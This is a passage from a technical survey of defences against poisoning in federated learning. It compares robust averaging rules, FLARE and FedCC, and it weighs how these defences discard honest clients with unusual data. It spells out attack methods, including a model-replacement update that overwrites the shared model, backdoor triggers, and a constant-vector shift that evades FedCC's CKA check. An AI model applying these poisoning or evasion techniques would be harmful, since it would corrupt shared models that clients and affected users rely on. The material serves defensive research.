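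Reaching the optimum also does not protect against backdoors. A model with many spare parameters can fit all the honest data and still misclassify images that contain the attacker's trigger. The honest clients' gradients would also be zero for this model, because none of their images contains the trigger. Karimireddy and colleagues restrict their analysis to overall accuracy and describe backdoors as an open problem.

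### How many attackers a server can tolerate

A fixed limit on heterogeneity can fail even for very simple models. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two honest clients fitting a straight line, with gradients $w$ and 0. The mean squared distance of the gradients from their average is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. The example does satisfy the condition above with $B^2 = 1$, because the squared length of the average gradient is also $w^2/4$.

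They therefore combine the two conditions and allow a mean squared distance of up to $\zeta^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2$. With $\zeta^2$ above zero, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless

$$\delta < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

This threshold is the breakdown point. Earlier theory had placed it at one half, whatever the data. Below the threshold, the squared gradient error can still be as large as

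$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1 - (2 + B^2)\,\delta}\cdot\zeta^2$$

The table shows what this means when $\zeta^2 = 1$.

| $B^2$ | Malicious fraction must be below | Minimum worst-case squared error with two malicious clients in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/5 | No limit |

The proof again uses two situations that look the same to the server. One group of clients has a steep error curve that is lowest at a distant value $z$. A second group of the same size has an equally steep curve that is lowest at 0. The remaining clients' curves are also lowest at 0 but almost flat, so their gradients are weak. Either steep group could be the malicious one. A larger $B^2$ allows the remaining clients' curves to be flatter and $z$ to be farther from 0. Once the malicious fraction reaches the breakdown point, there is no limit on how far $z$ can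 be from 0.

Allouah and colleagues compared this theory with an experiment on MNIST in 2023. Each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients sent gradients with the sign reversed. They tested four robust rules, averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, which here means four or more attackers. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to $B^2 = 2$. Other rules might have withstood the attack, but sign reversal is crude, and it succeeded with well under half of the clients malicious.

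If $\zeta^2$ is zero and clients send full gradients, the same theory from Allouah and colleagues requires only $\kappa B^2 < 1$ for exact convergence, which is weaker than the condition with the factor of 60. With two malicious clients in ten, a rule with the best possible $\kappa$ would allow $B^2$ up to 3, while the trimmed mean's proven value allows only about 0.37. Such a rule may therefore converge exactly in the cats, dogs and birds example, where $B^2$ is at least 2, but the proof does not guarantee this for the trimmed mean.

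### What could separate the two situations

To do better than these bounds, a detector needs an assumption or information from outside the updates. The assumption can be about honest clients, for example that their heterogeneity has a known limit or that they agree at the optimum. It can also be about attackers, as when Peng and colleagues consider only poisoned labels.

An operator may also have an estimate of how often attacks happen. Suppose that in the ten-client example everyone is honest nine times out of ten. Choosing $w = 0.45$ then gives an expected squared error of 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for the compromise at 0.25. But attackers decide how often to attack, and the squared error when they do is 0.2025.

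Outside information could be a root dataset, a small clean dataset held by the server. Ruan and colleagues say their analysis does not cover defences that use such data to score clients, but add that the data are often unavailable. If the server had a fair sample of all honest clients' data, it could check whether the average gradient was closer to $w$ or to $w - 0.5$. If the sample left out the kind of data the two clients have, the result would point to $w$ even if they were honest.

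More sophisticated analysis of the same updates is not enough. If the server runs the same inputs through the clients' models, compares their representations and clusters the results, it gets the same clusters in both situations. It still needs a reason to believe that one cluster is honest. If it trusts the largest cluster, it keeps the eight clients and removes the two, which is correct if the two are malicious but a mistake if they are honest and the only clients with a rare kind of data.

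## Robust averaging rules and the honest data they discard

In the ten-client example, a server that trusts the largest cluster follows the majority. Several common replacements for the plain average also follow the majority, but without forming clusters or flagging clients. When set to withstand two attackers, all five rules described below return $w$ for those ten gradients, so the two unusual clients have no effect on the model.

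### Five rules

The server receives updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and chooses $q$, the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives each update a score. The score is the sum of its squared distances to the $n-q-2$ other updates nearest to it, a set written here as $N_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others:

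$$\text{Krum} = x_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{l \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_l \rVert^2$$

Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates, a set written $S_m$. A common choice is $m = n - q$.

$$\text{Multi-Krum} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in S_m} x_i$$

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter $j$ it takes the middle of the $n$ values that the clients sent:

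$$\text{Median}_j = \text{median}(x_{1,j}, \dots, x_{n,j})$$

The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time. It sorts the values from lowest to highest, drops the $q$ lowest and the $q$ highest, and averages the rest. With $x_{(i),j}$ for the $i$-th lowest value,

$$\text{Trimmed}_j = \frac{1}{n - 2q} \sum_{i=q+1}^{n-q} x_{(i),j}$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

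$$\text{Geometric median} = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - x_i \rVert$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' updates. Minimizing the squared distances instead would give the plain average, which one very distant update could pull anywhere. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it in several passes. Krum is slower with many clients because it compares every pair of updates, or about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 clients.

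In an example with seven clients, one parameter and $q = 1$, five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A sixth honest client has unusual data and sends 2.5. The seventh is either malicious and sends 50, or honest and sends 1.1. With one parameter, the two medians are the same.

| Rule | Seventh client malicious | Seventh client honest |
|---|---|---|
| Average of honest clients (the target) | 1.33 | 1.30 |
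| Plain average | 8.29 | 1.30 |
| Krum | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping six | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Either median | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.42 | 1.14 |

Under attack, all the robust rules return values close to the target, while the plain average is far off. Without an attack, the plain average is exact and the robust rules return 1.10 or slightly more. The other six clients also average 1.10, so the sixth client has little or no effect on the robust rules' results.

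Multi-Krum's result matches the target in the first column because the server guessed the number of attackers correctly and the attacker was farther out than the unusual client. In the second column the guess is one too high, so multi-Krum drops the unusual client in the attacker's place. If a more careful attacker sent 2.0 instead of 50, multi-Krum would keep the attacker and drop the honest client.

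### What the rules assume about honest clients

Krum needs at least one honest update that closely approximates the average of all honest updates. The coordinate-wise median needs honest values to be spread about evenly on both sides of their average, since otherwise the median and the average differ. The trimmed mean only needs the honest values it cuts from the top and bottom to roughly balance. The geometric median tolerates a few distant clients, but most honest updates should lie around the average.

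These are reasonable expectations when the data are IID. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, assumes that every machine gets the same number of data points, all drawn independently from one distribution. Honest updates then differ only by sampling noise. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Chen, Su and Xu aim to recover one true set of parameters. Their method, which uses the geometric median, withstands $q$ faulty machines out of $m$ as long as $2(1+\epsilon)q \le m$ for some small fixed $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that allows 45 faulty machines in a hundred.

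Noise alone can make these rules fail, even with IID data. Karimireddy and colleagues note that similar failures occur when clients compute each gradient from a single example, but that larger batches easily fix them. Larger batches do not help when clients hold different classes.

### Losses with no attacker present

Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with $2n+1$ honest clients, numbered from 1, where client $i$ holds the value $(-1)^i$. With 21 clients, eleven hold −1 and ten hold +1. The average is −0.05, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return −1, so a server that used any of them in every round would always ignore the ten clients that hold +1. If one client switched from −1 to +1, the average would move by less than 0.1, but the three rules would return +1. The trimmed mean handles this case because it removes the same number of values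 from each end, but it fails when the unusual values all lie on one side, as in the seven-client example.

Robust averaging rules can discard even more honest data when a model has many parameters. In the earlier example, there are three honest clients, one with only cats, one with only dogs and one with only birds. Each client changes only three of the nine weights, those connected to its own animal's representation. So for each weight, one client sends a change and two send zero. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean with $q = 1$ are therefore zero for all nine weights, and the model learns nothing. Krum can only return one of the three updates, which would train the model on one animal. The geometric median equals the true average here, because the three updates are equally far from one another.

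In experiments from 2020 to 2022, Karimireddy and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy by training a digit classifier on MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers. They made the classes unequal in size, giving each digit only a fraction of the examples of the one before. In one version, every client received a random sample of this imbalanced dataset, and in the other, the clients' data were non-IID.

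| Rule | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |

Rare digits caused little trouble when all the clients had some of them. The rules lost 9 to 18 percentage points of accuracy only when clients held different data. Krum's figure is the least certain, with a standard deviation of almost 5 points. Centred clipping, which limits each client's influence instead of choosing among clients, reached 98.78% accuracy on the non-IID data.

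According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a score between 80% and 90% means the model has learned only the two or three most common digits. This is possible only if the test images have the same imbalance as the training images. Suppose each digit were half as common as the one before. The two most common digits would then make up 75% of the images and the three most common 88%, so a model could score 88% while failing on seven of the ten digits. Its average accuracy per digit would be 30%.

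### Who bears the loss

The loss falls on the clients whose examples the rule leaves out. Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, measured this loss for each client in a deliberately small case. Six honest clients train a model to compute the logical OR of two inputs. Half of each client's examples are of a kind they all share. The other half are of the same kind for five clients, while the sixth has a kind that no other client has. The server uses either Krum or a version of the trimmed mean that removes the entire models with the largest and smallest norms. In both cases it excludes one client per round.

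| Defence | All data | The five similar clients | The sixth client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Krum | 92% | 100% | 50% |

Both rules repeatedly removed the sixth client. Its special examples make up a twelfth of all the data, which matches the drop from 100% to 92%. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would see a loss of 8 points, but the model fails on half of the sixth client's data. The other five clients lose no accuracy, so they have no reason to report a problem.

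Rance and Svoboda note that a real server doesn't know how many attackers there are, so it can't follow a rule of excluding no one when there are none. They also point out that the five clients' data fit a second task, copying one of the two inputs. For that task, the sixth client's labels are wrong and the server would be right to remove it. The server receives the same models in both cases, so this is a small practical example of the limit on what a server can learn from updates.

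The case is extreme by design, and the effect was much smaller on ordinary data. Rance and Svoboda also trained a model on census records split at random among ten clients. The gap in accuracy between common and uncommon records grew by a median of 1.95 percentage points with the trimmed mean and 0.53 with Krum. However, even when CIFAR-10 was split at random, Krum ranked certain honest clients as less trustworthy than others round after round. A ranking that changed at random would eventually let every client's data into the model, but a stable one may exclude the same few clients throughout training.

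The model's errors often harm people other than the clients. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) observes that when the clients are hospitals, the errors affect patients and physicians. On a phone keyboard, they could affect people who type in a minority dialect.

How much influence a demographic group loses when the server discards a client's update depends on how the group's data are spread across clients. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) stresses that one client may hold data from several groups. A group with a few patients in each of twenty hospitals loses little when the server drops one hospital, but a group that mostly attends the dropped hospital can lose nearly all its influence. The server usually has no information about the groups in each client's data, so it may be unable to tell these cases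 apart.

Taik and colleagues list further harms to a client that the server wrongly treats as an adversary. Its reputation may suffer, and it may lose future work, payments and partners. Some schemes reward clients according to how much they improve the shared model, so a client whose data differ from the majority's may receive less money or a weaker model. Such clients may stop taking part, which would leave the next model with even less of their data.

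These are arguments about what could happen rather than measurements. Taik and colleagues cite 2023 work by Touat and Bouchenak on the misclassification of under-represented clients as adversaries. But of the 121 papers on fairness in federated learning that Taik and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the field they were meant for. Most split a standard dataset among simulated clients and used a rare class to stand in for a disadvantaged group. The size of the loss for real hospitals or dialect speakers is therefore largely unknown.

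### Attempts to give unusual clients more weight

One response is to increase the influence of clients on whose data the model performs badly. q-FFL weights each client by its current error raised to a power $q$ (a different quantity from the number of attackers). With a power of 1, a client whose error is twice as high counts twice as much. But Rance and Svoboda point out that this works against robust averaging, which removes the updates that q-FFL tries to amplify. q-FFL could also help attackers, since a malicious client that reports a high error would gain influence.

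Researchers have started to test for this conflict directly. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a screening method for servers that use q-FFL and checks whether it keeps the honest clients with high error. In its experiments, the server samples ten of 100 honest clients each round, and four malicious clients join them. The method also needs 20 trusted labelled examples per class, so it does not rely on the updates alone.

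Rance and Svoboda instead have the server measure how each client's model would change the gap in accuracy between groups and reject the clients that widen it. This worked well against an attack on CIFAR-10, where the gap grew by only 0.34 points. They then built a small dataset in which only one of the six clients has examples of one of the four possible inputs. Adding this client's model makes the shared model worse for the others at first, but it is necessary for a good final model. The server evaluated one round at a time and rejected the client, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. So the server can exclude useful data even when it evaluates models by their effects rather than by their distance from the rest.

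### What happens without a defence

The argument for accepting these losses is that a single attacker can otherwise ruin the model for everyone, including the clients with unusual data. Rance and Svoboda show this with an attack that makes the model perform well on some data and poorly on the rest.

The attacker first trains a model $x$ that has the faults it wants. It then trains a second model $w$ honestly on its own data, as an estimate of what the others will send. With ten clients of equal size, it submits $10x - 9w$. If the other nine models average to about $w$, the server computes

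$$\frac{(10x - 9w) + 9w}{10} = x$$

and replaces the shared model with the attacker's. The attacker does not need to see anyone else's update.

Rance and Svoboda ran this attack in every round, with one malicious client among the 10 or 100 taking part. The clients' data were IID. The table shows median accuracy over three trials. The Reddit task is to predict the next word in a comment, so accuracy is low even without an attack.

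| Task | Malicious clients | No defence | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.70% | 91.59% | 91.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 in 10 | 17.90% | 63.78% | 63.11% |
| Reddit | None | 18.08% | 17.82% | 18.08% |
| Reddit | 1 in 100 | 4.52% | 17.97% | 17.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted a model that recognises only two of the ten classes. Without a defence, the attack almost completely succeeded, and accuracy fell close to 20%, the most such a model can score. Krum and the trimmed mean prevented most of the damage, although accuracy still fell by nearly 30 points. On Reddit, they prevented almost all of it.

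When nobody attacked, the rules lowered accuracy by about one point or less. On CIFAR-10, Krum lost 1.1 points without an attack and saved 46 points under attack, so it raises expected accuracy if attackers strike more than about one training run in forty. But on the unevenly distributed (non-IID) digits, the coordinate-wise median lost 18 points. If it also saved 46 points under attack, it would raise expected accuracy only if attackers struck more than a quarter of runs. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different datasets. They also concern average accuracy, and a client like the sixth one above loses far more than the average in every run without an attack.

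Uneven data also weakened this attack when Rance and Svoboda gave the clients different mixes of classes, as one would expect if the attacker can infer less about the other clients from its own data. The attack still worked at the most uneven setting they tried.

### When the plain average does better

Plain averaging fails so badly here because the attacker can send any numbers. An attacker who can only change labels has less power. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a large organisation with a secure email system trains a spam filter on its users' reports. A malicious user can mark spam as legitimate mail but cannot interfere with the software that computes the update.

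Their two bounds are $\xi$, the largest distance from any honest client's gradient to the honest average $\bar g$, and $A$, the same for mislabelling clients. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients mislabel their data and their gradients average to $\bar p$, then the plain average is off by

$$\lVert (1-\delta)\,\bar g + \delta\,\bar p - \bar g \rVert = \delta\,\lVert \bar p - \bar g \rVert \le \delta A$$

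For a robust rule, the corresponding guarantee is $\rho\,\xi$, where $\rho$ measures the quality of the rule (lower is better). If the malicious fraction $\delta$ is less than a third, no rule can have $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$. With a fifth of the clients malicious, the plain average is off by at most $0.2A$ and the best possible guarantee for a robust rule is $0.33\,\xi$, so the plain average has the better guarantee whenever $A$ is less than $1.67\,\xi$.

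This depends on how uneven the data are. With IID data, $\xi$ is close to zero and the robust rules do much better. Peng and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order when each honest client has a single class to itself and the images of honest and malicious clients have similar overall brightness. Relabelling an image changes which weights the image pushes up or down, but can't make it push them much harder than it would with a correct label.

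In that situation, the plain average leaves a squared error of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ after long training. No method can achieve a better order without information about which clients are malicious. For the trimmed mean, the order is $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. The extra factor is only 1.6 when 10% of the clients are malicious, but 25 when 40% are.

In the example with three animals, suppose the label-flipping client, which labels its cats as dogs, joins the three honest clients. The plain average of the four updates is 0.12 from the honest average, and the coordinate-wise median is 0.32 from it. If the attacker multiplies its update by 100, which counts as model poisoning, the plain average moves to 11.7 from the honest average, while the median stays at 0.32.

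Peng and colleagues tested the theory in 2024 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which flipped its labels. They compared the plain average with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, LFighter and FABA, another robust rule. With IID data, the plain average was clearly the worst for the simple classifier on MNIST, but it came close to the attack-free accuracy with neural networks. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1, FABA and LFighter were the best or among the best. When each client had only one class, every method was less accurate than training without an attack, but the plain average came closest, and the trimmed mean failed altogether with neural networks. In this setting, the measured values of $A$ and $\xi$ were also close to each other, as the theory requires.

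Only one client in ten was malicious in these main tests, and few real federations have data as uneven as one class per client. Peng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues that offers some support from more realistic conditions. It found that plain averaging held up against poisoning in production systems where fewer than 0.1% of clients were malicious.

The guarantee also covers only the average gradient, and a small error in that average can still seriously harm the model's performance on one class, as the relabelled melanomas did in the FedGT experiment.

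## Comparing clients by their models' representations

Robust averaging rules compare updates number by number, but two networks with very different parameters can behave identically. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) warn in *FedMID* that a server that compares parameters may flag an honest client because of a difference like this. It may also miss an attacker, since small changes to many parameters can alter what a model does.

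Another approach compares the representations that clients' models compute for the same inputs. Han and colleagues trained five copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, from the same starting weights on the same CIFAR-10 images, changing only the order of the images. The copies' parameters moved farther apart during training, while the distances between the images' representations within each network hardly changed. In a second experiment, two of ten clients flipped labels. They divided the distance between honest clients by the distance between honest and malicious clients, so a lower ratio means the two groups are easier to separate. The ratio was far lower for representations than for parameters.

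However, the five copies all had the same images. The server can protect honest clients with unusual data by comparing representations only if models trained on different data also form similar ones.

### The penultimate-layer hypothesis

*FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the penultimate layer, whose output is the representation $h$ in the earlier three-class example. Its hypothesis is that, for the same inputs, this layer's outputs follow one distribution in honest models and another in poisoned models, even if the attacker keeps the poisoned model's parameters close to the honest ones.

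The training step gives some reason to expect this. Training on a photograph with label $y$ pushes its representation in the direction

$$w_y - \sum_k p_k\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ and $p_k$ are again the output layer's row of weights and the model's probability for class $k$. A cat labelled as a cat moves towards the cat row, whether the client has ten cats or ten thousand. A cat labelled as a dog moves towards the dog row. All clients start the round with the same rows, so honest clients that have cats push them the same way.

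Wang and colleagues add a bound on how much two models' predictions can differ. If the models have the same output weights $\Omega$ and give an input the representations $h_1$ and $h_2$, their class probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ satisfy

$$\lVert q_1 - q_2 \rVert \le \lVert \Omega \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

Two such models whose outputs for an input differ strongly must therefore represent it differently. But a model with a backdoor has normal outputs on images without the trigger, so the bound allows its representations of those images to be normal too. The bound also applies to honest clients. The work on logits calibration found that local training can cut a model's accuracy to almost zero on classes the client lacks. Such a model must represent those classes differently from other honest models, unless the difference is all in its output layer.

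Wang and colleagues' tests supported the hypothesis. They trained ten models on Kather, a set of 5,000 colorectal cancer images covering eight tissue types, with one client planting a backdoor. For each of three sample images, the nine honest models' representations lay close together and the malicious model's lay farther away. They report similar patterns on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and under untargeted attacks. By default, they divided the data evenly among the clients.

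The evidence from uneven data is more mixed. Lyu and colleagues measured distances between models' activations and found that label skew made honest and malicious models harder to tell apart, though still generally distinguishable. Luo and colleagues found that honest models became less alike in deeper layers, so the penultimate layer is among those where they differ most. In *FedCC*, Jeong, Son and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found the widest gap between honest and malicious clients in that layer, with both IID and non-IID data. The last two findings are compatible, because honest models may differ most from one another in the same layer where the attackers tested so far stand out most.

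### Maximum mean discrepancy and centered kernel alignment

To compare representations, the server needs a measure of how similar two sets of them are. FLARE and FedCC use different measures, but both start from a kernel, a function that scores how close two points are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

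Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions. In its squared form, it is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are independent representations from one model and $b$ and $b'$ are independent representations from the other. If the two distributions are the same, all three expected values are equal and the result is zero. If they are far apart, the last term vanishes and the result is large. The server estimates each expected value by averaging over the pairs it has.

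Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. For each model, the server makes a table of kernel scores between every pair of inputs. It then centres the table, subtracting row and column averages so that every row and column sums to zero. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the two centred tables,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

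CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Linear CKA uses the dot product as its kernel, and for a layer with a single neuron, it equals the squared correlation between the two models' activations.

CKA and MMD can both miss differences that change a model's predictions. Suppose model A gives every cat the representation (1, 0) and every dog (0, 1), while model B does the reverse. With the same output layer, B labels every cat a dog. CKA is still 1, its maximum, because both models keep cats together, dogs together and the two groups the same distance apart. On an equal mix of cats and dogs, MMD is zero because it doesn't depend on which input produced which point. MMD detects the swap only if the server uses unequal numbers of cats and dogs. With cats alone and $\sigma = 1$, the squared MMD is $1 + 1 - 2e^{-1} \approx 1.26$.

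| Change to one of the two models | MMD | CKA with a Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons, or rotate all representations | Usually changes | Stays the same |
| Add the same vector to every representation | Changes | Stays the same |
| Multiply every representation by the same number | Usually changes | Stays the same if $\sigma$ scales too |
| Exchange the representations of different inputs | Stays the same | Usually changes |

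### FLARE

FLARE compares every pair of clients in five steps:

1. The server feeds the same $m$ inputs to each client's model and records the penultimate layer's outputs.
2. It estimates the MMD between each pair of models.
3. For each client, it picks the half of the clients whose models are nearest by MMD. With ten clients, each one gets five neighbours.
4. It counts how often each client appears as a neighbour. If client $i$ appears $c_i$ times, its trust score is $$S_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(c_k/\tau)}$$ where the temperature $\tau$ is 1 in the experiments.
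5. It multiplies each update by the client's trust score and adds the results to the global model.

The server counts neighbours instead of averaging distances so that a group of attackers cannot gain trust merely by sending nearly identical models. If three attackers did this, their closeness to one another would lower their average distances, but it could add only two to each attacker's neighbour count.

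The main tests use ten clean inputs from a single class, which a trusted client could supply. Wang and colleagues found that seven were enough. An honest client with no examples of that class may still look unusual. FedMID feeds the models random noise instead of collected data. It then compares the distances between the inputs' representations within each model. Reordering a model's neurons does not change these distances.

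With $\tau = 1$, FLARE's trust scores differ steeply between clients, so they are a less gentle alternative to removing clients than they appear. Suppose seven honest clients have similar models and three attackers resemble one another. Each attacker picks the other two and three honest clients, while the honest clients pick only one another. Each attacker then has a count of 2, and the honest clients might have counts of 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5.

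| Count | Clients | Weight of each with $\tau = 1$ | Weight of each with $\tau = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 47% | 17% |
| 7 | 2 | 17% | 14% |
| 6 | 2 | 6% | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 2% | 9% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1% | 5% |

The three attackers together get less than 0.4% of the weight, but one honest client gets almost half. If the three clients with a count of 2 are instead honest and share a rare class, they still get less than 0.4%, so FLARE effectively removes them. A temperature of 5 would raise their combined weight to 15%, but it would do the same for three attackers.

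In their 2022 experiments, Wang and colleagues used ten clients, three of which were malicious in the untargeted attacks. Fang and colleagues designed these attacks. The attack on Krum pushes the model as far as it can against the direction of honest training while Krum still selects the malicious update. The attack on the median, which also targets the trimmed mean, picks values near the edge of the honest range for each parameter. If honest values run from 0.1 to 0.3 and honest training is raising the parameter, the attackers might send values between 0.05 and 0.1. The table shows test accuracy averaged over three runs.

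| Dataset and attack | Plain average | Coordinate-wise median | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 69.6% | 69.3% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Krum-directed | 62.4% | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, median-directed | 58.8% | 60.3% | 67.5% |
| Kather, none | 78.8% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Kather, Krum-directed | 69.0% | 66.1% | 76.4% |
| Kather, median-directed | 18.0% | 64.2% | 77.5% |

FLARE kept nearly all of its accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly more accurate under one attack than under none, so differences of half a point mean little. It also reduced the success rate of two backdoor attacks to zero on all three datasets, whereas 8% to 92% of attempts succeeded under plain averaging. This protection lasted only while fewer than about 30% of clients were malicious, although FLARE's design assumes only that fewer than half are malicious.

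These results provide little evidence about honest clients with unusual data. The test on non-IID data used Fashion-MNIST and reported only how often backdoors succeeded, which was 1.6% and 5% with FLARE. According to the 2025 journal version of *FLARE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues sorted the images by label, cut them into 200 pieces and gave each of ten clients 20 pieces, so every client had eight, nine or all ten of the classes. This split is mild compared with giving each client two labels, and it doesn't show how much weight FLARE would give a client with a rare class. The journal version acknowledges that honest but novel data can be hard to tell from malicious behaviour.

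### How FedCC works

FedCC avoids the need for server data by comparing the layer's weights instead of its outputs. Jeong and colleagues published it in 2022 and substantially revised it in May 2025. The revised algorithm runs as follows:

1. The server takes the weights of the second-to-last layer from the global model and from each client's model.
2. It computes the CKA between the global layer and each client's layer, using a Gaussian kernel. Each client now has one score.
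3. It rescales all the scores to add up to 1. These are the first set of averaging weights.
4. It splits the scores into two groups with two-means clustering, which seeks the split with the smallest total squared distance between the scores and their group's average.
5. It takes the larger group as honest. If the groups are the same size, it takes the one that the clustering program happens to have numbered 1.
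6. It rescales the scores within the larger group to add up to 1. These are the second set of weights.
7. For the penultimate layer, it averages only the larger group, using the second set. For every other layer, including the output layer, it averages all the clients, using the first set.

The server treats the larger group as honest, whether its scores are high or low, because it assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. Other defences choose between clusters differently.

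Comparing each client only with the global model takes ten comparisons for ten clients, whereas FLARE, which compares every pair, needs 45. But two clients can have the same score even if their models changed in completely different ways, so an attacker and an honest client with rare data may be indistinguishable. Jeong and colleagues argue theoretically that honest clients resemble one another more than they resemble attackers, but their algorithm never measures how similar any two clients are.

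### Exclusion or soft weighting

FedCC excludes suspicious clients at the penultimate layer, because the second set of weights has no entries for clients outside the larger group. Jeong and colleagues nevertheless write that it uses soft weighting and reduces the influence of these clients "without excluding them outright". When discussing their results, however, they describe FedCC as filtering out malicious clients, and they attribute the loss of accuracy with more attackers mainly to averaging fewer clients. The simpler 2022 version excluded the smaller group from the whole model and gave all other clients equal weight.

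The effect of this exclusion depends on the share of the network's parameters that are in the penultimate layer. Based on the layer sizes that Jeong and colleagues list, that share is about 97% for Fashion-MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10 and 0.2% for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A client outside the larger group therefore loses nearly all its influence over the Fashion-MNIST model's parameters but hardly any over the CIFAR-100 model's.

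The soft weights in the other layers may offer little protection. If seven honest clients have scores around 0.94 and three attackers have scores around 0.61, the attackers get 22% of the weight in those layers, compared with 30% under plain averaging. An attacker could also multiply its changes to those layers by 100 without changing its score, which depends only on the penultimate layer. FedCC did well in tests with boosted backdoor updates, so either the attackers' scores in those tests were much lower or the code differs from the printed algorithm.

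### Weights are not representations

The penultimate layer's weights determine how a model turns the previous layer's values into a representation. The representation itself also depends on the input and on all the earlier layers, so two clients with identical penultimate weights could still represent the same photograph differently if their earlier layers differ.

CKA's invariance to rotation also becomes a problem when it is applied to weights. Ignoring a rotation makes sense when the server compares activations, because the next layer can adapt to it. But the server averages each client's weights with those of other clients, and a rotated layer does not fit with the rest.

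Adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix is a worse problem. The Gaussian kernel depends only on the differences between rows, so the CKA score does not change. A malicious client could train this layer honestly, add the same very large vector to every row and receive the same score as an honest client. FedCC would then group the two together and average the damaged layer into the model. Limiting the size of updates would prevent very large shifts, but smaller ones would still not affect the score. None of the attacks Jeong and colleagues tested exploits this weakness.

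### Ten invented scores

Two-means clustering always makes two groups, even when there are no attackers. The examples below use invented CKA scores for ten clients. They include two kinds of honest clients: "common" clients, whose data is like most others', and "rare-class" clients, who have classes that few others have.

| Clients and their scores | Clients excluded from the penultimate layer |
|---|---|
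| Seven common: 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96. Three attackers: 0.58, 0.61, 0.64 | The three attackers |
| The same seven common clients. Three rare-class: 0.81, 0.83, 0.84 | The three rare-class clients |
| Ten common: 0.940, 0.941, 0.943, 0.944, 0.956, 0.957, 0.958, 0.959, 0.960, 0.961 | The four lowest-scoring common clients |
| Four common: 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96. Three rare-class: 0.81, 0.83, 0.84. Three attackers: 0.58, 0.61, 0.64 | The three attackers |
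| The same four common and three rare-class clients. Three attackers imitating common clients: 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 | The three rare-class clients |

In the first case, the clustering works perfectly. In the second, nobody is attacking, but the algorithm excludes all the clients that have the rare classes. The gap between the groups is only 0.08, compared with 0.28 in the first case, but the algorithm has no minimum gap below which it keeps every client. In the third case, the ten scores differ by only 0.02, and the algorithm still leaves four honest clients' updates out of the penultimate layer.

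The last two cases show that a crude attack can protect rare-class clients, because obvious attackers form the smaller group and leave the rare-class clients in the larger one. When the attackers imitate common clients, the rare-class clients are the outliers again. The attackers' share of the penultimate layer then rises from 30% under plain averaging to about 43%, because the server has removed three of the seven honest clients.

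A threshold that keeps every client when the gap is small would help in the third case. It would not resolve the second, because a careful attack could also produce a gap of 0.08.

### Experimental results for FedCC

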